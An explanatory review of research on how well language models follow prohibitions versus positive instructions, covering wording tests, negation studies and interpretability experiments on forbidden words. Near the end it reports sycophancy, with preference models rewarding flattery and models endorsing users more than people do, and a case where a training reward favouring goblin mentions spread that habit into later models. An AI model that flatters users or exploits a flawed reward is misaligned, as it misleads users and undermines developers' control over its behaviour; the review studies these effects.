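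Taken at face value, the results slightly favor the negative rules. But an agent that wasn't going to leave temporary files behind can follow a rule against it without effort, whereas a rule to write a summary always takes some work.

Models also follow some bans far more often than others. When Vasileva gave models a single rule, they avoided digits 99% of the time but a particular letter only 47% of the time. They followed a ban on one word and a requirement to include certain words equally often when either was the only rule, but across all prompt lengths they followed the ban more often, at 90% against 80%. When two rules conflicted, the models did not consistently favour bans or requirements. They followed a ban on digits over a requirement for numbers with a given sum, but they included a required word despite a ban on one of its letters.

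Everyday experience has the opposite bias. People often forbid something after a model has done it, so their prohibitions target things the model is inclined to do. The rule "don't apologize" is meant to stop a habit, whereas "answer in English" may ask for what the model would have done anyway. The rule about apologies will therefore fail more often even if negative wording has no effect.

A fair test therefore states one requirement both ways, gives the same models the same tasks, and checks the replies with the same program. Even if the negative rule does worse than the positive one in such a test, it can still be much better than no rule. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models played Taboo, a game in which the player describes a word without using certain related words. Models that didn't know the forbidden words avoided them in only about 25% to 34% of their descriptions, and listing the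 words in the prompt cut the violations substantially. In Varshney and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o likewise almost never broke the company prohibitions during ordinary conversations.

### One word count, many wordings

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, ran a matched test called WISE. They wrote 100 short factual questions, each with a required answer length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They put the rule and the question in the user's message and used no system prompt. Thirteen models from seven companies answered every question three times under each wording, and a program counted the words in the whole reply. The main results leave out two Gemini models, whose recorded answers were about three words long whatever the required length.

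When told "Answer using exactly eight words" (or whichever number applied), the models hit the target 49.5% of the time. The rate was 39.0% with "Do not use more or fewer than eight words", 40.8% with "Never" in place of "Do not", and 28.9% with "Avoid using any number of words other than eight". The average error, counting correct answers as zero, was 0.7 words with the positive instruction, 1.0 with "Do not" and 3.0 with "Avoid".

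Some of the failures look trivial. Asked about the largest planet, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the five-word answer "Jupiter is the largest planet" under the positive wording, but added "here" to the end under the "Avoid" wording. DeepSeek Chat answered the same question with only "Jupiter" when the rule was "Use no word count except 5".

Two other negative sentences did about as well as the positive instruction, which weakens the preceding evidence against negative wording. "Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words" scored 50.1%, and "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly eight words" scored 46.9%. Chance could explain the difference between either score and the positive instruction's.

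Zhan and colleagues then tried two longer positive sentences on nine of the models. One put the number at the end: "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly eight." Compliance fell from 54.9% with the original positive instruction to 36.7% with this one, nearly as low as the 33.8% with "Avoid using any number of words other than eight".

The table compares every wording with the original positive instruction, using the same models for both. N stands for the required number.

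| Wording | Difference from "Answer using exactly N words" |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | +0.7 points |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | −2.6 |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words | −6.7 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | −8.6 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | −10.4 |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | −12.2 |
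| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words | −15.2 |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N | −18.2 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | −20.5 |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N | −23.9 |
| Use no word count except N | −30.5 |

Negation can't be the only cause, because the two positive sentences are not at the top. The order perfectly matches how the wordings state the number. The top three contain the phrase "exactly N words", the next four contain "N words" without "exactly", and the bottom four end with the bare number. Models may follow the rule more reliably when the sentence contains a phrase that describes the required answer. But this pattern was identified after the results were known, in only eleven sentences, so it needs a new test. Zhan and colleagues attribute the differences to a combination of length, the position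 of the number, sentence structure and negation.

Negation could still have some effect of its own. Among the four wordings that end with the number, the only positive one lost the least, but among the three that contain "exactly N words", the only positive one lost the most.

The good result for "Do not fail to" is poor evidence that models handle double negatives well. The rest of the sentence is the positive instruction, word for word, so a model that ignored those four words would still do the right thing.

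The main problem with the negative wordings probably isn't that they are hard to understand, at least for people. Five annotators judged whether the positive instruction and five of the "avoid" and "no other length" wordings required exactly the stated number of words. For each wording, they answered yes in at least 90% of their judgments. They were unanimous about "Your answer should have no length other than N words", yet the models did 12.2 points worse with it than with the positive instruction. The annotators didn't judge the "Do not" and "Never" sentences, though neither is obviously harder to understand.

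### The same sentence on different models

Models differed widely in how they responded to negative wording. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest with the positive instruction and did no worse with "Do not use more or fewer than", as their average went from 67.8% to 68.4%. The average of the other eight fell from 42.6% to 28.0%. Those eight included DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is neither small nor old and dropped from 55.0% to 29.7%.

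Even the three strongest models did poorly with some wordings. Opus 4.8 did about as well with "Avoid using any number of words other than" as with the positive instruction. But its score fell from 80.7% to 35.7% when a positive sentence put the number at the end, and to 24.0% with "Use no word count except". Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did well with the positive sentence that ended with the number, but lost about 15 points with the "Avoid" sentence. Developers therefore can't assume a wording that works on one model will work on another.

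Comparisons between models also depend on the wording. When the rule was worded "Use no word count except", Sonnet 4.6 replaced Opus 4.8 as the best model, and 24.1% of model pairs swapped order. A benchmark that words each rule in only one way may partly measure how well each model follows that particular wording.

### Keywords, ranges and data formats

WISE also tested three other kinds of rule, with six models in the main comparison for each. In one, the model had to use a given keyword exactly once. Compliance was 77.4% with positive wording, 55.3% with a direct prohibition and 44.3% with "avoid". Direct prohibition reduced compliance more than in the word-count test, but the effect varied just as much between models. GPT-4o mini's compliance fell from 70.3% with the positive wording to 12.3% with the direct prohibition, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.0% with the positive wording,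 88.3% with the prohibition and 91.0% with "avoid".

Most of the failures were replies that left the keyword out. In Zhan and colleagues' results with a seventh model included, the share of such replies was 22.8% with positive wording and 58.9% with "avoid". One plausible explanation is that the models treated a negative sentence about a word as a ban on the word. If so, they applied a prohibition too broadly, whereas a model that apologizes despite a rule against it fails to apply one.

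The effect was smaller when the rule was looser and accepted any answer of 8 to 12 words. The models then complied 89.4% of the time with the positive wording, 85.8% with a direct prohibition and 80.6% with "avoid". Chance could explain the difference between the first two figures, but probably not the difference between the positive wording and "avoid".

The last test required a reply in JSON, a standard text format for data, with certain fields and nothing else. The "avoid" wording did best, with 20.6% of replies passing, compared with 16.1% for a direct prohibition and 13.1% for the positive wording. Many models failed almost every time, often because they wrapped the data in formatting marks that the checker didn't accept.

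The JSON result is weaker evidence for negative wording than the averages suggest, because GPT-4o mini accounts for the whole gain. Its score rose from 7.0% with the positive wording to 55.0% with "avoid". The other five models scored about half a percentage point lower on average with "avoid". The test shows that negative wording can help one model follow one rule, but it gives little reason to write formatting rules as prohibitions.

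### One policy in four styles

The wording of a rule can matter even more in a coding agent's configuration file. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, tested almost the same rule as McMillan. It required the agent to put the comment "# @tracked" in every Python function it added or changed. The researchers put this rule on the last line of each project's existing file, in one of four styles.

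The prescriptive version told the agent to add the comment to every such function. The explanatory version also explained that the project's audit system used the comment to identify functions an agent had touched. The conditional version began "If you add or modify a Python function" and then told the agent to add the comment. The prohibitive version was "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment", followed by where the comment should go.

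Each agent worked on 86 tasks from ten code repositories, three times for each style. A session counted as compliant only if every function the agent added or changed had the comment.

| Model | Prescriptive | Explanatory | Conditional | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
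| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The prohibitive version did worse than the prescriptive one on all four models. The gap was 54 points on Sonnet 5 but only 7 points on Opus 5, where it was not statistically significant. The two open models rarely followed the rule in any style, so their scores could not fall much further. They also ran in different agent software from the Claude models, which may have contributed to their low scores.

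Tasks from the same repository share code and instructions, so the 86 tasks provide less independent evidence than 86 unrelated tasks would. This makes the small differences in the table less certain, but it is unlikely to explain the 54-point gap.

The prohibitive sentence is an unusual prohibition, though, because "Never... without" is a double negative. The agent has to infer from a rule about when it may change a function that it should add a comment. WISE's "Do not fail to" sentence, which did no harm, was also a double negative, but it left the positive instruction intact.

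There's no sign that agents obeyed the prohibitive version by not touching any functions. Tsuchida and colleagues dropped sessions in which the agent added or changed no Python function, and they dropped almost the same number for each version, 74 for the prohibitive and 72 for the prescriptive, out of 1,032.

Each style had only one wording, so the low score may be due to that wording and not to prohibitions in general. It's also hard to rephrase a rule that requires adding something as a prohibition without using a double negative, so the result may not apply to simple bans such as "never commit credentials", which the paper gives as an example of the policies developers write.

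The other styles are further evidence that negation isn't the only thing that matters. The conditional version contains no negative word, yet it lowered Sonnet 5's score by 36 points. Opus 5 scored even lower with it than with the prohibitive version, although that difference could be chance. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that an agent overlooks a conditional rule more easily because it first has to judge whether its own action meets the condition.

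The results for the explanatory version, which adds only a reason to the full prescriptive instruction, are harder to account for. Adding the reason made almost no difference on Opus 5, lowered compliance by 22 points on Sonnet 5, and raised it from 6.7% to 20.4% on gpt-oss. Only one reason was tested, so it's impossible to tell whether models react to reasons in general or to this one about auditing their work.

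### Understanding "not" and obeying it

Doubts about negative rules also draw on older research into whether language models understand negation. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) found that BERT, an early language model, completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". Further training on labelled examples did teach it to tell true sentences from false ones. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3 and related models. According to a summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), larger models were no better at noticing negation, and sometimes worse, unless they had been instruction-tuned.

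Newer models still make some of these mistakes. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave eight models ordinary questions and negated versions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the original correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40% of the time. Some of these repeats may be sensible guesses, since a person could easily take the question about Spain for a typo and answer "Madrid".

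Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the apology case. If a model corrects several mistakes without apologizing, as the rule requires, and then apologizes for the next one, it presumably understood the rule.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* summarizes a study of ethical dilemmas with more alarming results. Open-source models approved of forbidden actions in 77% of cases when the wording contained a simple negation, and in 100% when the negation was more complex. The study did not test how well models follow prohibitions in system prompts, so these figures are not strong evidence against phrasing rules that way.

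In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, including one about a repairman who could rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. The models had to agree or disagree with a statement such as "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". Disagreeing with a "should not" statement counted as endorsing the action. By that measure, four small open models endorsed the action 24% of the time under "should" and 77% of the time under "should not".

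So these models disagreed with about three quarters of the statements, regardless of which position the statements took. This is a serious inconsistency, but it's different from disobeying a prohibition. The larger commercial models changed much less. By the same measure, endorsement rose from 25% to 34% for the American models and fell from 37% to 21% for the Chinese ones.

Human annotators read a sample of the replies and found that 39 of the 102 counted as endorsements didn't endorse the action. In most of those 39, the model's reasoning was against it. Using the annotators' labels, Elkins and Chun estimated genuine endorsement across the models at 34% under "should" and 26% under "should not", so the apparent increase under simple negation disappeared.

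The 100% figure comes from statements such as "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store", which add a goal and a condition as well as changing the negation. Elkins and Chun say they tested how models judge an action, not whether models obey prohibitions in system prompts. Their results therefore can't be used as a failure rate for rules such as "don't apologize".

### How large the disadvantage is

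Rewording a simple positive requirement with a plain "do not" or "never" can lower compliance by around ten percentage points on average, as it did for exact word counts. The average drop was twice as large for keywords, and for length ranges it was too small to be sure it was real. More roundabout wording can lower compliance further, whether or not it is negative.

An average is a poor forecast for any one model. The problem may fade as models improve, but a developer can't count on a recent model to make the wording irrelevant. The strongest models in WISE lost nothing with "Do not", and the less capable of the two Claude models in Tsuchida and colleagues' study was far more sensitive to wording. However, Sonnet 5 lost 54 points with "Never... without", even though the older Sonnet 4.6 had no trouble with "Do not" in the word-count test. The two tests used different rules, so they don't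 show that the newer model is worse with negatives in general.

Both matched tests also reworded positive requirements as negative sentences, which were usually more awkward. Few people would write "Avoid using any number of words other than eight" in a real prompt. With an ordinary ban, the positive version is the awkward one. "Don't use the word 'synergy'" is short and clear, while a strictly equivalent positive rule would be something like "Use only words other than 'synergy'". If awkward wording causes much of the loss, this positive version could easily do worse than the ban. Neither study tested rewording a ban as a positive rule, and neither put its rules in a system prompt.

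"Don't apologize" is even harder to test fairly, because it has no natural positive equivalent. A user could replace it with "When you make a mistake, start with the corrected fact", but that is a different rule. It covers only how the reply begins, so the model could follow it and still apologize in the second sentence. If the new rule led to fewer apologies, the reason might be that the model had something specific to do, rather than that the word "don't" was gone.

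## What happens inside a model when a word is forbidden

A popular explanation for failed prohibitions is that naming a thing brings it to mind. People told not to think of a white bear think of one, and similarly, the word "apologize" in "don't apologize" supposedly makes an apology more likely. Researchers can test this on models with public weights by measuring a forbidden word's probability with and without the rule and recording the model's internal computation as it answers.

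### White bears

The white bear comes from a 1987 experiment on people, reported in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*. Wegner, Schneider and colleagues asked 34 students to say aloud whatever came to mind for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they thought of one. For another five minutes, the students tried to think of one. Half did the two tasks in the reverse order.

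The students mentioned the bear or rang the bell 6.8 times on average while trying not to think of it, compared with 19.2 times while trying to think of it, so the instruction worked, though imperfectly. Paradoxically, students who first suppressed the thought and were then told to think of the bear did so about 22 times, compared with about 16 times for students who started by thinking of it.

Wegner later explained such results with ironic process theory. *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) describes the theory this way. A person suppressing a thought deliberately looks for other things to think about, while an automatic process keeps checking for the unwanted thought. A second task takes effort away from the search but leaves the checking intact, so the thought comes up more often. The paper's analysis of 31 studies fits this account. People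 trying to suppress a thought had it more often than people told to concentrate on it, but only when they were also doing another demanding task. The rebound after suppression appeared with or without the second task. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* argues that switching between tasks may explain part of the effect.

Even people who are told not to think of something usually think of it less while they are trying. The analogy with models is also loose. A rule in a system prompt stays in force, so there is no later period when the model is free to do what the rule forbids. The studies of people also compare trying to suppress a thought with trying to think it, whereas someone writing a prompt wants to know what would have happened without the rule.

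A prohibition can have two opposite effects on the probability of the forbidden word. It can lower that probability, which is called suppression, but naming the word can also raise it, which is called priming. Both may occur at once, in which case the measured change in probability is only the net result.

### The forbidden concept stays active

The first part of the popular explanation is well supported. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, gave Llama 3.1 8B requests such as "Describe an arctic environment", either alone, with an instruction to include a white bear, or with an instruction not to mention one. They trained simple classifiers to detect each of 17 concepts in the model's internal activity. The signal for a concept was generally strongest when the prompt asked for it, somewhat weaker when the prompt forbade it,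 and much weaker when the prompt didn't mention it.

Part of this is expected, because a prompt containing "white bear" will produce activity related to white bears at those words. At the prompt's last token, where the model begins its reply, the difference peaked in the first few layers and then shrank.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar ordering from a different test. Models were told to write a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". In every model tested, internal activity matched the word less when the model was told not to think about it than when it was told to, but still more than normal.

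None of this shows that forbidding a word makes a model more likely to write it. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that a model may need to keep some representation of a concept to avoid it. Researchers have to measure the word's probability to find out whether a prohibition backfires.

### Semantic pressure

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, did this for one seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The 2,500 prompts each called for a one-word answer, such as "Spill the ___" or "The capital of France is ___". Rana kept a prompt only if a second model gave the intended answer without seeing it. Rana put the rule, "Do not use the word" followed by the intended answer, just before the question in the user's message and left the system prompt at the model's default.

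The central quantity is semantic pressure, written P₀, which is the probability that the model would give the forbidden word if nothing forbade it. Rana computed it from the same prompt without the rule, adding up the different ways of writing the word:

P₀ = Σ P(spelling) × P(the word ends there, given that spelling)

The spellings differ in capital letters and in whether a space comes first. The second factor ensures that "Paris" counts and "Parisian" doesn't.

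Rana then added the rule and drew 16 replies to each prompt, or 40,000 in all. The more likely the word had been without the rule, the more often it appeared despite the rule:

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Replies containing the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

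The curve that Rana fitted to these replies is

violation probability = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a function that turns any number into a probability. For P₀ = 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.67 and the curve gives about 6%. For P₀ = 0.9, the sum is −0.47 and the curve gives about 39%. The measured rates in the lowest and highest groups were 5% and 44%, a little further apart, probably because many of those prompts had a P₀ close to 0 or 1. At those extremes the curve gives 5% and 45%.

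Semantic pressure is good at predicting the average for a group of prompts, but individual prompts vary widely around the curve, so it is much worse at predicting the result for any one of them.

The rule helps most at high pressure, even though it fails 44% of the time there. Weighted by the number of failures and successes, Rana's averages show that the rule lowered the word's probability by about 56 percentage points in the highest-pressure group. In the lowest-pressure group, it made almost no difference on average because the model was unlikely to use the word anyway.

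These questions are also an unusually hard test. The only correct answer is the forbidden word, and the model must reply with a single word, so it has to break the rule or answer badly. In Vasileva's writing tasks, the models had plenty of other words available, and they nearly always avoided a single banned word when the ban was the only rule.

### The last six layers

To find out what goes wrong, Rana compared the 624 prompts on which the model failed with the 1,876 on which it succeeded. For this comparison, the model always picked the most likely token, and a prompt counted as a failure if the answer contained the forbidden word.

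Qwen2.5-7B passes every token through 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the information at the current position using associations learned in training. Both add their output to a running list of numbers, which the model converts into probabilities for the next token after the last layer.

A technique called the logit lens applies that final conversion after each layer to estimate which word the model would produce if it stopped there. The forbidden word's estimated probability stayed close to zero through layer 21, with or without the rule, and emerged only in layers 22 to 27. When the model obeyed the rule, the probability rose until about layer 25 and then fell, but when it broke the rule, the probability kept rising.

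For prompts with a P₀ of at least 0.8, Rana found that the rule cut the probability of the word's first token from 0.93 to 0.22 when the model obeyed, but only from 0.94 to 0.86 when it didn't. The two groups started at almost the same probability and differed mainly in how much the rule lowered it.

Rana also measured how much each part of a layer contributed to the word's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. In the last layer, the feed-forward network added 12.4 to the score in high-pressure failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. If the scores of competing words stay the same, the feed-forward difference multiplies the forbidden word's odds by about 16, and the attention difference multiplies them by about 1.5. Without the rule, the contributions were nearly identical in the two groups.

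This contrast is partly circular. A prompt counts as a failure because the model gives the forbidden word a high probability, so the scores that produce that probability tend to be higher in failures. The comparison shows where successes and failures differ inside the model, but it doesn't explain why the rule worked on one question and not on another.

Activation patching provides evidence about cause. The experimenter runs the model with and without the rule, copies one layer's activations from the run without the rule into the run with it, and lets the remaining layers finish. Rana did this for 250 prompts at the position where the answer begins. Copying from any of the first 18 layers changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01. When the model had obeyed the rule, copying after layer 26 raised the probability by 0.24, and copying after layer 27 raised it by 0.38.

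The result for layer 27 was inevitable, because no layers remain to change the answer. The result for layer 25 is more informative, because copying there raised the probability by at most 0.07. The last two layers must therefore have restored most of the suppression, presumably by drawing on the rule again. This means that suppression at the position of the answer happens very late in this model, though the model may process the rule much earlier at other positions, such as the words of the rule itself.

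### How often the rule primes the word

The rule raised the forbidden word's probability in 27.2% of failures and 12.8% of successes. It did so for about 410 of the 2,500 prompts, and 41% of those failed, compared with 22% of the rest. This looks like priming, and it is associated with failure, but most failures happened without it. In 40% of failures, the rule lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to stop the model from using the word. In the other 33%, the rule barely changed the probability.

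In failures at low pressure, the rule typically raised the word's probability, by an average of 0.41 across the 62 failures with a P₀ below 0.2. The direction of this change follows largely from how the study defines failure, although Rana argues otherwise. A word with a probability under 0.2 is rarely the most likely answer, so a prompt that starts there is unlikely to fail unless the probability rises. But the definition doesn't explain why 62 such prompts failed. Forbidding the word seems to have led the model to use it in about 6% of the low-pressure questions.

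Even in these cases, the prohibition may have acted as a hint rather than as priming in the white-bear sense. The forbidden word was always the expected answer, so a model that didn't know how to complete "Spill the ___" could learn the answer from being told not to say "beans". A researcher could separate the two explanations by naming the word without forbidding it, or by forbidding a word that isn't the answer.

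The model's attention gave no evidence that priming causes failure. Averaged over layers, the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes.

The first version of the paper lacked this comparison with successes. Priming occurs in 94.1% of failures and 94.4% of successes if it is defined as either more attention to the word or a rise in its probability. The first version also had measurement errors. It counted overlapping spellings more than once when calculating semantic pressure, left out the model's chat template, applied one step of the logit lens twice at the last layer, and let earlier patches contaminate later ones. Its confidence intervals were calculated as if the 16 replies to a prompt were independent. Rana reran every experiment for the corrected version, which describes priming as "real but not the rule". Summaries based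 on the first version may give priming a larger role than the corrected results support.

### A response that is too weak

Studies of ordinary negation describe a similar contest. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models pairs of unfinished sentences that differed only in a negation, such as "An animal that cannot fly is a" and its positive counterpart. The models preferred the right answer in 92% to 97% of the positive sentences but only 45% to 58% of the negative ones. Yet adding the negation shifted their preference towards the right answer in at least 95% of pairs, so the models nearly always responded to it, but often too weakly to change their answer.

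Some of the opposition came from attention in the middle and later layers, which favoured familiar associations, such as birds with flying. When the researchers blocked those layers from drawing information from the rest of the sentence, Mistral 7B's accuracy on negative sentences rose from 45% to 66%. They used the same test sentences to choose the best layer at which to start blocking in each model, so the gain would probably be smaller on new sentences.

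Yoon and colleagues measured attention inside Gemma 3 12B as it answered questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In one part of the model, attention to words that point to the original answer, such as "Spain", fell from 36% to 9% when the model correctly changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it wrongly repeated the original. The model also repeated the original answer more often when it had been more confident of it, which resembles Rana's result for semantic pressure.

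Doubling the changes that the negation produced in selected feed-forward units led the model to abandon its original answer in 41% of the failed cases. This is good evidence that the model did respond to the negation in those cases, but too weakly.

The two studies disagree about how the response works. Zhou and colleagues found that models mainly construct a representation of the alternative, so that "not gas" promotes "solid". They saw signs of this in more than 80% of their examples and signs of direct suppression in more than 30%. Yoon and colleagues found that the model suppresses the original answer and promotes a favourite answer of the same type, often without adjusting for which answer it has to exclude. If the favourite is the forbidden answer, the model promotes the same answer it is suppressing.

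Neither study tested rules about what a model may say. If constructing an alternative is important for following those rules too, prohibitions that don't suggest one may be harder to follow. For example, "don't apologize" allows almost any other response, while "not gas" narrows the options to solids and liquids.

### White bears in nine models

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for ironic rebound in nine open models. Their dataset, ReboundBench, has 5,000 prompts that introduce a topic, forbid a word and then continue with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. One prompt asks for something about farm animals, forbids "sheep", and continues with text about cows and pigs. The researchers measured the probability that the forbidden word would come next.

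In most of the models, the forbidden word was more likely soon after the rule than after a long stretch of text. The effect was generally strongest when that text was about the same topic and weakest when it repeated what came before. Mann and colleagues call this effect rebound and conclude that the rule makes models more likely to produce the word.

Their baseline doesn't support that conclusion. It was the word's average probability after the longest texts, where they assumed the rule had lost its influence. But models tend to repeat words that appeared recently in their input, so an instruction to mention sheep, or a passing remark about sheep, might produce the same pattern. The researchers also defined a comparison with prompts that had no rule, but their main rebound figures don't use it.

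The study reports rebound in bits, and each bit is a doubling of the word's probability. A word that goes from one chance in a million to one in 8,000 has gained seven bits but will still almost never appear. The study measured only probabilities and didn't have the models write replies, so its figures can't be converted into a failure rate.

Another problem is that five of the nine models, including GPT-2 Small and GPT-NeoX-20B, had no instruction tuning, so there was little reason to expect them to obey. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions, showed almost no rebound. Mann and colleagues suggest that its training on synthetic data may be the reason. Instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3 8B Instruct did show a rebound.

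To look for the cause, they switched off each of that Llama model's more than 1,000 attention heads in turn. About 27% of the heads raised the forbidden word's probability, 30% lowered it and the rest made little difference. A group of 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The strongest suppressing heads were around layers 8 to 13 of the model's 32, and the strongest amplifying ones were in layers 12 to 17.

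This part of the study is more useful than the rebound figures because switching off a head directly tests its influence. But without a comparison prompt that mentions the word and doesn't forbid it, we can't tell whether the amplifying heads respond to prohibitions or copy any recent word.

### Attention to the word "not"

If prohibitions fail because models attend too little to the negation, models that attend to it more should follow prohibitions better. Barreto and Jana (2025), in *This is not a Disimprovement*, devised the negative token attention score to measure this attention. For each sentence, they found the last "no", "never" or "not" and added up the attention that every position gave to it, across all heads and layers. A model's score is the average of these sums over all sentences.

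Within each of five model families, models with higher attention scores were also more accurate at judging whether statements were true or false, with correlations from 0.82 to nearly 1. The test set contained about 90,000 sentences, many of them negated. In IBM's Granite family, the 2-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the 3-billion one, 57.8% to 50.3%, and also had the higher attention score.

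Each correlation is based on only three models, and Barreto and Jana don't claim statistical significance. In the GPT-2 family, the correlation was 0.99 even though accuracy ranged only from 49.9% to 50.4%, which is what guessing would produce. The score is also a sum, so a model with more heads and layers can score higher without giving the negation a larger share of its attention.

Their own prompts are a better test because they changed the score within a single model. Telling Qwen2.5-14B to watch for words like "not", "no" and "never" raised its score from 621 to 830 but lowered its accuracy from 66.9% to 66.3%. Warning it about negation and misleading sentences instead lowered the score to 593 and raised accuracy to 68.6%. More attention to the negation evidently isn't enough by itself to improve accuracy.

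### Where the accounts conflict

All three studies are compatible with the idea that a model can register a negation and still produce the wrong word. They differ on which part of the model is responsible. Rana found that attention to the rule was nearly the same in failures and successes, and the feed-forward networks in the last layers made the larger difference. Mann and colleagues point to a few attention heads in the middle layers. Barreto and Jana emphasize total attention to the negation.

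The conflict with the attention score is the easiest to resolve, because Barreto and Jana compared different models, while Rana compared prompts on one model. Better models might attend more to negation in general, even if attention doesn't determine which questions a given model gets wrong.

Rana's results are also compatible with a role for a few middle-layer heads. Rana averaged attention across each layer's heads, which could hide a few that behave differently. In Llama 3.1 8B, Ramnauth and Scassellati found that average attention to the forbidden words was lower when the prompt forbade them than when it asked for them, but some middle-layer heads showed the opposite. The heads could also influence the answer indirectly, by changing what the late feed-forward networks receive. Rana's patching, which covered whole layers at one position, couldn't detect this. To settle the question, someone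 would have to switch off individual heads in the same model, on the same prompts, and check whether the late layers change.

The evidence for priming is harder to combine. Rana compared each prompt with and without the rule and found a rise in a minority of failures. Mann and colleagues report a rise in most models, but their baseline can't separate priming from recency. Rana's estimate is therefore the better guide, though it comes from only one model.

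### Small models and short answers

The models in these experiments are small. Rana's has 7 billion parameters, the Llama model whose heads Mann and colleagues switched off has 8 billion, and Barreto and Jana's largest has 14 billion. Outsiders can't examine the internals of Claude, GPT or Gemini in this way. Yoon and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 makes the same kind of mistake with negated questions, but the cause could be different. Rana's model also had to answer with its first token, while many newer models reason before they answer, which gives them a chance to check the obvious word against the rule and reject it.

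In a one-word answer, the model can fail at only one point. In a longer reply, the semantic pressure of a word changes with every token. The word "sorry" has almost no chance of appearing in the middle of a recipe, but may be very likely at the start of a reply to a complaint. It's also unclear how priming would work when a model apologizes in words the rule never mentions, such as "my mistake".

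Rana's curve may not predict how well a rule like "don't apologize" works in a real conversation. The curve describes one model answering questions whose only correct answer was forbidden, with the rule a few words before the question. In a real conversation, the rule may be thousands of tokens back in the system prompt, and the model can correct its mistake without saying sorry. If the curve did apply, a model that apologizes after 60% of complaints without the rule would still apologize after about 22% of them with it.

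## Why trained habits such as apologizing survive a rule against them

Many models have learned in training to apologize when someone complains, and a rule against apologizing has to overcome that habit each time. The rule ought otherwise to be easier to follow than in Rana's case, because a model can answer a complaint without using the forbidden words, which Rana's questions didn't allow.

### Where the habits come from

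*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". Examples include routine praise, stock openings and canned reassurance.

Preference training can turn a mild tendency into a strong habit, because the preference model that scores a chat model's answers judges them somewhat differently than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared preference models' choices with people's on features such as flattery, padding and vagueness. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so the models rewarded what people slightly disliked. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that reward models' sensitivity to style can also lead training to favor familiar phrasing over quality.

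People's preferences also contribute to these habits. Wu and colleagues describe research by Cheng and colleagues in which 11 models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, advice that validated them made them less willing to repair a conflict, but they still preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it.

The best-documented case of a trained habit taking hold is ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that this use rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced much of the rise to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per reply as the rest of ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the training reward meant to encourage a nerdy style tended to score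 answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI thinks the habit then reinforced itself, because developers reuse a model's outputs as training examples. GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, never had a Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4 did.

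OpenAI therefore fell back on a prohibition. The standing instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding agent, forbid any talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request (quoted in Willison, 2026). The ban appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*, which quotes Ars Technica. OpenAI's account gives no figures for how well the ban works.

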